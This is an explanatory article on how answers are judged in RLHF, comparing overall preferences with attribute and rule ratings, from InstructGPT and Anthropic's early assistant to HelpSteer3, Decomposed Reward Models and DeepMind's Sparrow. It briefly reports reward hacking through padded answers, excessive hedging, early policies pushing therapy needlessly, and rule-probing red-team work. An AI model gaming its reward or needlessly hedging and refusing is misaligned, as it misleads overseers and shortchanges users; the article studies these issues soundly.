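# Separate attribute scores or one overall preference: how answers are judged when training AI assistants

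## How judgments of answers become a training signal

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it often continues the text of a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, much of which requires judgments of its answers. At first these judgments always came from people, usually paid contractors, but now they often come from another language model. This way of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

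Raters can read two answers and pick the better one (an overall preference), or they can score each answer on attributes such as correctness, length and harm (attribute ratings). The training algorithm usually works with one number per answer, so someone has to combine the separate scores, and much of the disagreement about label formats stems from that step.

### From sampled answers to a trained assistant

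*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using a method that later work builds on. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for the training. OpenAI first fine-tuned its model GPT-3 on example answers that the contractors had written for roughly 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends). For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for an answer instead of a next word. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the assistant being trained, called the policy, wrote new answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm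 adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In that last stage, the reward model scores the answers so that no human has to read them, but it only approximates the raters' judgments. If training optimizes against it hard enough, the policy ends up producing answers that score well without being good, a failure researchers call reward hacking. A familiar example is padding, where the policy learns to ramble because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

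To keep this in check, developers charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the model before reinforcement learning, and β scales the penalty. If training has made an answer twenty times more likely, the penalty is about 3β, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The average penalty over the policy's answers is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, so it is commonly called the "KL penalty".

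The training recipe has changed a good deal since 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular simpler alternative, trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of a maths problem or runs the code, so no one has to judge the answer. Judgments still matter for questions that a program can't mark. Lambert reports that in academic research AI raters do about as well as people, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

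### Two ways to fit a reward model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer is friendly and four sentences long. It says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, work in some mild detergent, and dab any remaining colour with chlorine bleach. The bleach would ruin the jumper. The other answer is entirely correct and warns against bleach, but it runs to six paragraphs, two of them about the chemistry of wool. A rater reads both and prefers the long one.

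The standard way to learn from this verdict is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(long preferred) = σ( r(long) − r(short) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as making this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

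loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model currently gives the long answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the long answer is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would change the reward model more. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a Bradley-Terry score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

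A ranking of several answers can be split into pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled comparisons from different rankings together, because comparisons from the same ranking are very similar. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the answer the rater happened to be using. The label "long answer preferred" contains no information about bleach, so a reward model trained only on this pair could just as well learn that raters prefer answers with more chemistry. Distinguishing between these explanations requires many other pairs, including some with long wrong answers and short right ones.

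A regression reward model learns from ratings instead. The rater gives each answer a number for each attribute, and the reward model has one output per attribute. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, train theirs on 19 attributes with the plain squared error:

loss = Σ_k ( predicted score on attribute k − rater's score on attribute k )²

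Suppose a rater scores answers on correctness and verbosity, each from 0 to 4, where a higher verbosity score means a wordier answer, not a better one. The rater gives the short answer 2 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the reward model predicts 3 and 1.5. The loss is (3 − 2)² + (1.5 − 1)² = 1.25, and most of it comes from overestimating correctness, which is the error training should fix. The calculation doesn't use the long answer. However, the reward model now produces two numbers, while training the policy requires one, and the loss doesn't determine how to combine them.

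### What each kind of label keeps and loses

Overall preferences and attribute ratings differ in more than one respect. A rater may give one verdict or a verdict on each of several qualities, may compare two answers or score each by itself, and may judge an answer as a whole or piece by piece. These choices can be combined freely. For example, a rater can compare two answers on correctness alone, or give a single answer one overall mark out of seven, as OpenAI's contractors also did.

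Experiments often change several of these things at once. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had the same group of workers compare whole answers on overall quality and, separately, read single answers and mark the stretches of text that contained particular types of error. The two sets of labels differ in all three respects, so any difference in results cannot be attributed to one of them without further tests. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed a different source of confusion by having annotators rate both answers to a prompt on five attributes and then choose between them, so that both kinds of label cover identical text.

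For the wool question, the main formats would leave behind something like this:

| Format | What the rater records | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | The long answer is better | The reason, the size of the gap, and whether either answer is any good |
| Overall rating of each answer alone | Short: 3 out of 5. Long: 3 out of 5 | Which one the rater would pick |
| Attribute ratings, 0 to 4 | Short: correctness 2, verbosity 1. Long: correctness 4, verbosity 4 | Where the error is, and how much it matters next to the length |
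| Rule violation label for "do not give advice that damages property" | Short: broken. Long: not broken | Everything outside the rule, including the length |
| Marked errors | Short: last sentence false. Long: two paragraphs irrelevant | How serious each error is, and what the answers do well |
| Rubric, a checklist written for this prompt | "Says to blot first": both pass. "Warns against bleach": only the long one passes | Whatever the author of the checklist did not think of |

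Google DeepMind used rule violation labels for its assistant Sparrow, and the attribute ratings follow the pattern of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

When developers convert ratings into comparisons, they lose the size of the difference between the scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that a pair of answers scored 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3. Raters can also record how strongly they prefer an answer ("slightly better", "much better"), but according to Lambert, developers usually reduce these scales to a plain choice before training.

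Ratings lose information as well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Part of this is probably due to the coarseness of a five-point scale rather than to rating itself.

Whether an answer is judged as a whole or in parts affects the reinforcement learning. A score for the whole answer normally goes to its last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. The short answer therefore gets one low score for all four sentences, although only the one about bleach has a mistake. With enough samples the algorithm can identify which sentence lowered the score, but this is slow. Labeling the sentence directly puts the penalty where the mistake is. Process reward models apply the same idea to step-by-step reasoning, scoring each step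 as correct, neutral or incorrect.

### How far raters agree

A label is of little use if another rater would have given a different one. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently raters give the same item the same label, most simply as a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They call such rates quite high, but whether they are depends on how often the raters would have agreed by chance.

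In a chapter on annotator agreement, Artstein shows how badly a raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Annotators had to mark the words in a text that describe the renaming of a gene, about 200 out of more than 19,000. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

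κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the gene example P_e is also about 98%, and kappa comes out at roughly −0.01.

Correcting for chance agreement can change how overall preferences compare with separate labels. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, and 5 of those answers are the same, they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.44. For the 72.6% agreement on overall preferences, chance would give 50% if there are no ties and each side wins half the time, so kappa is 0.45. In this example, the harm label has much higher raw agreement but is no more reliable after the correction.

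When raters score answers on a scale, a measure of their agreement should count 3 against 4 as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 4. Weighted kappa does this by giving partial credit when scores are close. Krippendorff's alpha does the same, and it also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. To calculate alpha, researchers divide the disagreement they observe by the amount that chance alone would produce, then subtract the result from 1.

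All of these coefficients depend on researchers' assumptions and choices. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that nobody observes "chance" agreement. It follows from a model of how raters would behave, and kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. The figure also depends on which labels the researchers keep. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the weighted kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489, and it rose to 0.878 after the team removed outlying votes and pairs without a clear winner. The customary verbal grades ("moderate", "substantial") come from behavioural research with human raters, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls it a category error to use them as a pass mark for AI judges. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure.

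Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two raters who know nothing about wool may both accept the advice to use bleach.

### Who does the weighing

OpenAI's contractors gave both kinds of judgment. They ranked answers and also marked whether each one contained invented facts, harmful advice, sexual content and several other things, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. When the contractors judged answers for the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two answers differently in training and evaluation.

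The dispute over label formats is about who should weigh an answer's qualities against each other. A rater who gives an overall preference weighs them while comparing the two answers. If raters label each quality separately, the developer combines the labels afterwards, using a rule such as a weighted sum.

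## The case for one overall preference

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to say exactly how they weighed the qualities of each. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic trained an early assistant. They expect human feedback to be most useful for this kind of judgment, where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalize.

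How much an error matters depends on the context. The bleach advice in the short answer about the wool jumper matters more than the two unnecessary paragraphs of chemistry in the other answer. If the short answer had instead been wrong about the year chemists first made bleach, many raters would still have preferred it. A rater adjusts for this while reading. A weighted sum with fixed weights adjusts for it only if raters lower the correctness score according to how serious the error is, which means they do part of the weighing themselves.

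How much each attribute should count can depend on the case. For OpenAI's final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception for an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A developer could turn these instructions into a formula, but only after deciding how much "much more helpful" is and which subjects count as high-stakes.

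Overall preferences can also reflect faults that the developer didn't think to list as attributes. Suppose a third answer to the wool question is correct, safe and short, but makes a joke about the user's drinking after every step. It would get full marks for correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, but most raters would prefer an answer without the jokes. The developer could add an attribute for "everything else", but that comes close to asking for an overall rating.

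The case is also practical. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that detailed human annotations are expensive, while large collections of plain comparisons already exist and are easier to extend.

### Overall preferences in the first assistants

OpenAI had tried the approach on a narrower task before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and published almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries. Their instructions listed six qualities, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with style. Raters were supposed to give more weight to qualities higher on the list, but the researchers told them there were no fixed rules for trading one off against another and that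 they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

In one of the harder cases, the post was by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary included doubts about trying on dresses that she never quite expressed. The second was accurate but missed the general point. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Both choices seem defensible to me, and a reward model trained on one rater's verdict would learn that rater's trade-off between accuracy and capturing the general point.

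The same raters scored some summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues used these scores only to evaluate finished models, and trained the reward model only on the comparisons. The resulting model beat the supervised baseline, which was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, on all four scores and especially on coverage. Its summaries scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the baseline. So training on a single overall preference improved several qualities that the reward model had no separate labels for. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, and length differences explain about a third of the model's advantage in the comparisons.

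InstructGPT followed the same pattern. Raters filled in the separate labels before they ranked the answers, which may have improved the rankings by making the raters look for particular faults. OpenAI used the labels to compare finished models. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Most of the other faults were too rare to show statistically significant differences.

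OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. It asked more specific questions instead, for example about violent content. This supports the view that some qualities are hard to score in isolation. However, a rater who considers harm as part of an overall preference has to speculate just as much, and the label doesn't show that they did.

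InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have favoured answers that hedged, teaching the reward model to favour hedging in general. The developers could have penalised excessive hedging directly by giving it a separate label, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

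Anthropic's early assistant is a less pure example. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response, which comes close to an overall preference. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which is a comparison on one attribute. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

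This left Anthropic with two sets of labels to combine. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful response to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Training on a mixture solved this, and the researchers also tried weighting the two losses:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising the weight λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger reward models were apparently better at distinguishing between kinds of request, so the exact weight mattered less.

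The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness still mattered in the reinforcement learning. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, and partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The mixture of prompts was therefore a weight that the developers chose. In its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets separate when it trained comparison models on human feedback.

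The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, or a kappa of roughly 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". The reward model made its most confident mistakes on pairs where one response admitted ignorance and the other sounded thorough but was misleading. A rater giving an overall preference can weigh accuracy properly only if they notice the errors, and assertive wording can make errors harder to notice.

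### HelpSteer3-Preference

Later projects put much more effort into the quality of the comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. The company asked raters to score several attributes for its first HelpSteer datasets, but it didn't ask for attribute scores for this one.

About 46% of the comparisons are on general questions, and the rest cover science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two models from a pool of 17 answered each one. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models.

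Between three and five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose one of seven options:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1 | Response 1 is much better, better, or slightly better |
| 1, 2, 3 | Response 2 is slightly better, better, or much better |
| −100 | Neither response is valid |

There is no option for a tie. Each annotator also justified the choice in one or two sentences.

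The team then discarded every pair in which at least one annotator had marked both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2. The final label is the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number. If five annotators gave −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the team would keep 2, 2 and 3, and the label would be 2. If only three annotators scored a pair and gave −2, 1 and 2, the team would drop it because the scores differ by up to 4. The team published pairs whose average rounded to 0 but left them out of reward model training.

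After this filtering, the weighted kappa was a high 0.890. Because the filter removes disagreement by design, this figure measures how consistent the published labels are, not how well two new annotators would agree on a random pair. In the example with five annotators, two preferred the other response, but the final label does not show this. The team also removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so annotators rarely had to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness, a choice that had caused Anthropic trouble.

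Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the comparisons, starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested the models on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a subtly wrong one, including cases where the wrong answer is longer or more neatly formatted. JudgeBench contains correct and incorrect answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

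| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, the three other parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous dataset | 77.3% | 68.6% |

The two best scores come from different reward models, neither of which was trained on all the data. In spring 2025, these scores were about ten points above the best published results for reward models of this type, which were 70.1% and 64.3%. But the same Llama model trained on the older dataset already beat those results by about five points, so the new comparisons account for about five points on each benchmark.

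The results also show how much an overall preference depends on the guidelines and the annotators. For code, the guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons did poorly on benchmark coding questions where only correctness counts, scoring 65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the emphasis on style may be the reason. If so, a developer could not easily use these labels to reward correctness alone, because each label combines correctness with style.

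Answer length affected the two best reward models very differently. When both answers were concise, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was wordier, accuracy fell to 78.3% for the multilingual model and 59.8% for the model trained on the other three parts. Both had learned from the same kind of label, so the difference must come from the prompts, the answers or the annotators.

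The more length-sensitive reward model nevertheless produced the better assistant. The team used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further, then tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the more length-sensitive model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Overall preferences can train a strong assistant, but a reward model's benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably predict how strong that assistant will be.

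### Finding the reasons behind the verdicts

The obvious objection to overall preferences is that they don't record why the rater preferred an answer. Written justifications help a person who reads them, but the standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. These did better on both benchmarks but used more than 100 times the compute per judgment, and their critiques still don't score each attribute separately.

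Luo and colleagues try to recover such scores from plain comparisons, with a method they call Decomposed Reward Models. It works as follows:

1. Run each prompt and answer through a language model or an existing reward model, and record its internal representation of the text just before the output. This is a list of numbers, φ(x, y), with 2,048 entries in the smallest model they used. An ordinary reward model computes its score as w · φ(x, y), where w is a single learned list of weights.
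2. For each comparison, subtract the rejected answer's representation from the chosen one's: z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected). The researchers did this for a collection of 550,000 pairs, judged partly by people and partly by GPT models.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
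4. Treat each direction w_k as a small reward model, or "head", with the score w_k · φ(x, y). PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is the good one, so keep both w_k and −w_k. The main experiments used 50 directions and therefore 100 heads.
5. To fit a new user or a particular quality, take a few comparisons that reflect it and calculate each head's average Bradley-Terry loss L_k on them. Head k gets a weight proportional to exp(−L_k), and the final score is the weighted sum. A head with a loss of 0.2 gets about twice the weight of a head with a loss of 0.9.

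Some heads were good at recognizing particular qualities. With a small reward model based on Google's Gemma, one head picked the more humorous answer in 96.4% of test pairs, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model with one score. For user-friendliness, the best head got 79.8%, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary model. The researchers chose the best of 100 heads on the test data itself, which inflates the method's scores. But luck can't explain these results, because each quality had at least 80 test pairs, and the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would get only about 64%.

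The weighted sums also did well. Given five comparisons for each quality, the method averaged 90.0% across five qualities with the Gemma model, while the ordinary reward model averaged 71.4%. The ordinary model didn't use the five comparisons, so a fairer baseline is a set of 100 random directions weighted in the same way. The better of two such sets averaged 84.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many heads and a few relevant examples, and less came from PCA. PCA contributed more with a larger Llama model, where the ordinary reward model scored 84.4%, random directions 87.5% and the full method 93.1%.

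The theory behind step 3 is weaker than the results, so the case for the method has to rest on the experiments. Luo and colleagues give an approximate derivation in which the best preference direction satisfies the same kind of equation as a principal component. The derivation contains a constant whose value they don't state. It works out to −1/4, which would make the variance along that direction negative, an impossible result.

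PCA also makes little use of the raters' choices. If raters had made the opposite choice in every pair, each z would become −z and PCA would find the same directions. It finds ways in which the paired answers differ, whether or not raters cared about them. Information about people's preferences enters mainly through the examples in step 5 and through the model in step 1, if it is a reward model.

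This is one reason why a recovered dimension may not match a quality people have a name for. Another is that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, even though real qualities overlap. In the experiments, the weights that worked for storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with those that worked for humour. One head was the best at both humour and user-friendliness, so neither name describes it properly.

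*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the components interpretable. Luo and colleagues are more careful. They didn't inspect every head by hand, and they warn that the method doesn't control what a head means, so a head could capture a harmful preference. A developer can get a humour score from plain comparisons, but finding it still takes a few pairs that someone has judged for humour.

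## The case for asking about each rule: Sparrow

Luo and colleagues searched for separate qualities in comparisons that raters had already made, but a developer can also ask about each quality from the start. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could search the internet for evidence. Glaese and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote down rules for good dialogue and asked raters about each rule separately, and they also asked which of several answers was best.

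VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reports that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for deployment. Today's assistants are far more capable, so Sparrow's scores are out of date. The project's comparison of specific and general questions has dated less, because it depends on how people judge a conversation as well as on the model.

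### The 23 rules

DeepMind wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and Glaese and colleagues broke these goals down into 23 rules. The rules on helpfulness require Sparrow, for instance, to answer the user's question. A rule against pretending to have a human identity covers one kind of incorrect statement. The rules on harm forbid threats, hateful or insulting comments, and several kinds of risky advice. They also include a general rule against harm.

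Some of these rules forbid answers that users may like. A user who asks a chatbot where it grew up may enjoy a story about a Welsh village more than being told it is a computer program. If raters pick the more engaging answer, the reward model learns to score the story higher. A separate question about whether the chatbot claims to be human lets raters record the false claim even when they prefer the story.

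Correctness was harder to turn into questions. DeepMind's summary of the project, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), says that even experts find it difficult to verify Sparrow's answers. Raters therefore judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence Sparrow quoted supported it. These questions are easier to judge, but a false answer can still pass both if the quoted web page is wrong.

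DeepMind drew on research into harmful language and consulted experts, but it called the rules preliminary. It thought a better set would need input from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists, and a wide range of users and affected groups.

### Choosing answers and trying to break rules

Raters worked on two main tasks. In the preference task, they saw several possible answers from Sparrow and chose the one they liked most. Some answers came with evidence from the web and others didn't, so the reward model could also learn when an answer needs evidence.

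In the probing task, DeepMind gave a rater one rule and asked them to steer the conversation so that Sparrow would break it. The rater then judged whether it had. For the rule on human identity, a rater might ask a few harmless questions before a personal one. In one conversation DeepMind published, the user asks some factual questions about the International Space Station, then asks whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow follows the rule by answering that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere.

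Probing produces examples of failures that are rare in ordinary conversations. Few users accidentally provoke the model into making a threat, so the preference data might contain almost no threats. With probing, the developer decides how many conversations to collect for each rule and can collect more for a rule that the model keeps breaking.

However, a rater who has just worked hard to trick the model has a reason to count a borderline answer as a success. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind project, reduced this problem. It also gave each attacker one rule to target, but two other people judged the conversation. If their judgments differed widely, a third person read their reasons and gave another judgment.

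### Two reward models

Glaese and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of label. The preference reward model gives an answer one overall score, much as OpenAI's did. The rule reward model takes the dialogue and the text of one rule, and estimates whether Sparrow broke that rule. To check an answer against five rules, the developer runs the model five times, changing only the rule.

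A model shared across all the rules can use what it learned from insults when it judges hateful comments, whereas a separate classifier for each rule would need enough examples of its own. The shared model still scores each rule separately, so the developer can drop a rule or give it more weight without asking raters to judge the conversations again.

The developer still has to combine the scores. DeepMind did so in two places, with a different formula in each.

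The first formula is for reranking, which means sampling several answers from the model and showing the user only the one with the highest score. Let p be an answer's preference score, a the average preference score, and q₁ to qₙ the estimated probabilities that the answer keeps each of n rules. The formula is

reranking score = [ e^p / (e^p + e^a) ] · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

The part in square brackets equals σ(p − a), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. It is 0.5 for an answer with an average preference score and approaches 1 for one with a very high score. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the nth root of their product.

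The second formula supplies the reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = norm(p) + norm( (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n )

Here the rule scores are combined in an ordinary arithmetic mean. "Norm" stands for normalizing, which puts the two parts on a comparable scale. Without it, the preference score could outweigh the rule scores because it can vary more than they can, as they are probabilities and must stay between 0 and 1. The weights still have to be chosen, and adding the two normalized parts is a choice to count a typical difference in preference about as much as a typical difference in rule-keeping.

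### Why the two means can disagree

Suppose there are five rules and two answers that raters like equally well. Answer A almost certainly follows four of the rules and breaks the fifth. There is slight doubt about whether Answer B follows each of the five.

| Answer | Rule scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

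Answer A scores higher under the reinforcement learning formula, but B scores higher under the reranking formula. A policy could therefore learn during training to write answers like A, which the reranking step would then reject.

The arithmetic mean favours the answer that is expected to keep more rules, which is 3.85 for A and 3.75 for B. The geometric mean favours the answer with the better chance of keeping every rule. If the five probabilities are independent, that chance is the product of the scores, about 4% for A and 24% for B. When a single violation is serious, as with a threat, the geometric mean is closer to what a developer wants.

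Even with the geometric mean, an answer like A, which almost certainly breaks a rule, can still win if it is fairly popular. Suppose B has an average preference score, so that its preference term is 0.5 and its reranking score is 0.375. A overtakes B once its own preference term passes 0.71, which takes a preference score about 0.9 above the average. In a Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose an answer with that lead over B 71% of the time. But the preference term can never exceed 1, so if B's is above about 0.70, A can't win however much raters like it.

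Adding rules also reduces each rule's effect on the combined score. If five rules all score 0.95, dropping one to 0.05 lowers the geometric mean to 0.53. With 23 rules, the same drop lowers the geometric mean only to 0.84 and the arithmetic mean to 0.91. Both formulas also give every rule the same weight, so a threat lowers the combined score no more than a claim to have a human identity. A developer who wants threats to count for more has to add a weight or a hard limit, and later work on criteria that offset each other tries several ways to do this.

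### Specific rules against one general rule

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by asking a single question about harm. Glaese and colleagues compared the two approaches using 1,078 dialogues to test whether the specific questions were worth the extra effort.

| | Specific rules | One general harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Classifier AUC, all the data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
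| Classifier AUC, half the data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random dialogue with a violation gets a higher violation score than a random dialogue without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The classifier trained on specific rules did better with half the data than the one trained on the general rule did with all of it. Halving the data also reduced its performance by less, 0.04 compared with 0.08. This is good evidence for asking about specific rules when a developer has a fixed number of conversations to learn from.

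Sparrow is weaker evidence that asking about each rule is better on a fixed budget. A rater who checks a conversation against several rules makes several judgments, so the same number of conversations can take much more paid work. The classifier may also have improved just because it had more labels per conversation.

The agreement figures fit OpenAI's decision to drop its question about "potentially harmful" answers. To answer such a general question, each rater has to supply a personal definition of harm. In the Sparrow project, agreement on overall preferences had an alpha of 0.44, between the two figures for rules. That comparison is loose, because choosing among answers is a different task from judging whether an answer breaks a rule.

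Agreement across several rules can also look better than it is if researchers pool the labels. Suppose a model breaks one rule in 90% of conversations and another in 10%, and two raters mark violations at random at those rates, without reading the conversations. They will disagree 18% of the time on each rule. In the pooled labels, half of all judgments are violations, so the disagreement expected by chance is 50%, and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64. For each rule on its own, alpha would be zero. A higher alpha for specific rules is therefore most convincing when it also holds within single rules.

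Even when the question names a rule, raters disagree about what counts as breaking it. Weidinger and colleagues collected 8,360 conversations that each targeted one rule, and measured raters' agreement within six broad policy areas. Agreement (alpha) was 0.50 on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and 0.47 when they reduced the scale to two options. In their written reasons, some raters said that a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule, and others said it didn't. When a user had tricked the model into a harmful reply late in a conversation, some raters blamed the user.

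Judgments also depend on who the rater is. When an attack targeted a particular demographic group, raters from that group judged the hate speech rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. A more precise rule could settle the cases about fiction, but it probably wouldn't remove a difference that comes from raters' experience of hate speech.

An experiment at Anthropic found more support for asking a general question. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a language model, rather than a person, choose between pairs of answers. In one version, the model followed four principles for each of five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. In the other, it followed only broad instructions to choose what was best for humanity. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of choices.

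The reward model based on the general principle was only slightly worse at discouraging the specific traits. It also beat a reward model trained on human comparisons at recognizing ordinary harmful answers, even though its training data did not target them. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Both reward models had 175 billion parameters, and Kundu and colleagues found that smaller models were worse at recognizing many of the traits.

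The two experiments are compatible. Human raters have different ideas of harm, so their answers to a general question vary. A single AI judge applies one idea of harm, so a vague instruction needn't make its labels so inconsistent, but nobody has written that idea down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on legal theory and AI, warns that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which can favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to notice before people use the system. A specific rule leaves less to the model's interpretation, and people can read it and object to it.

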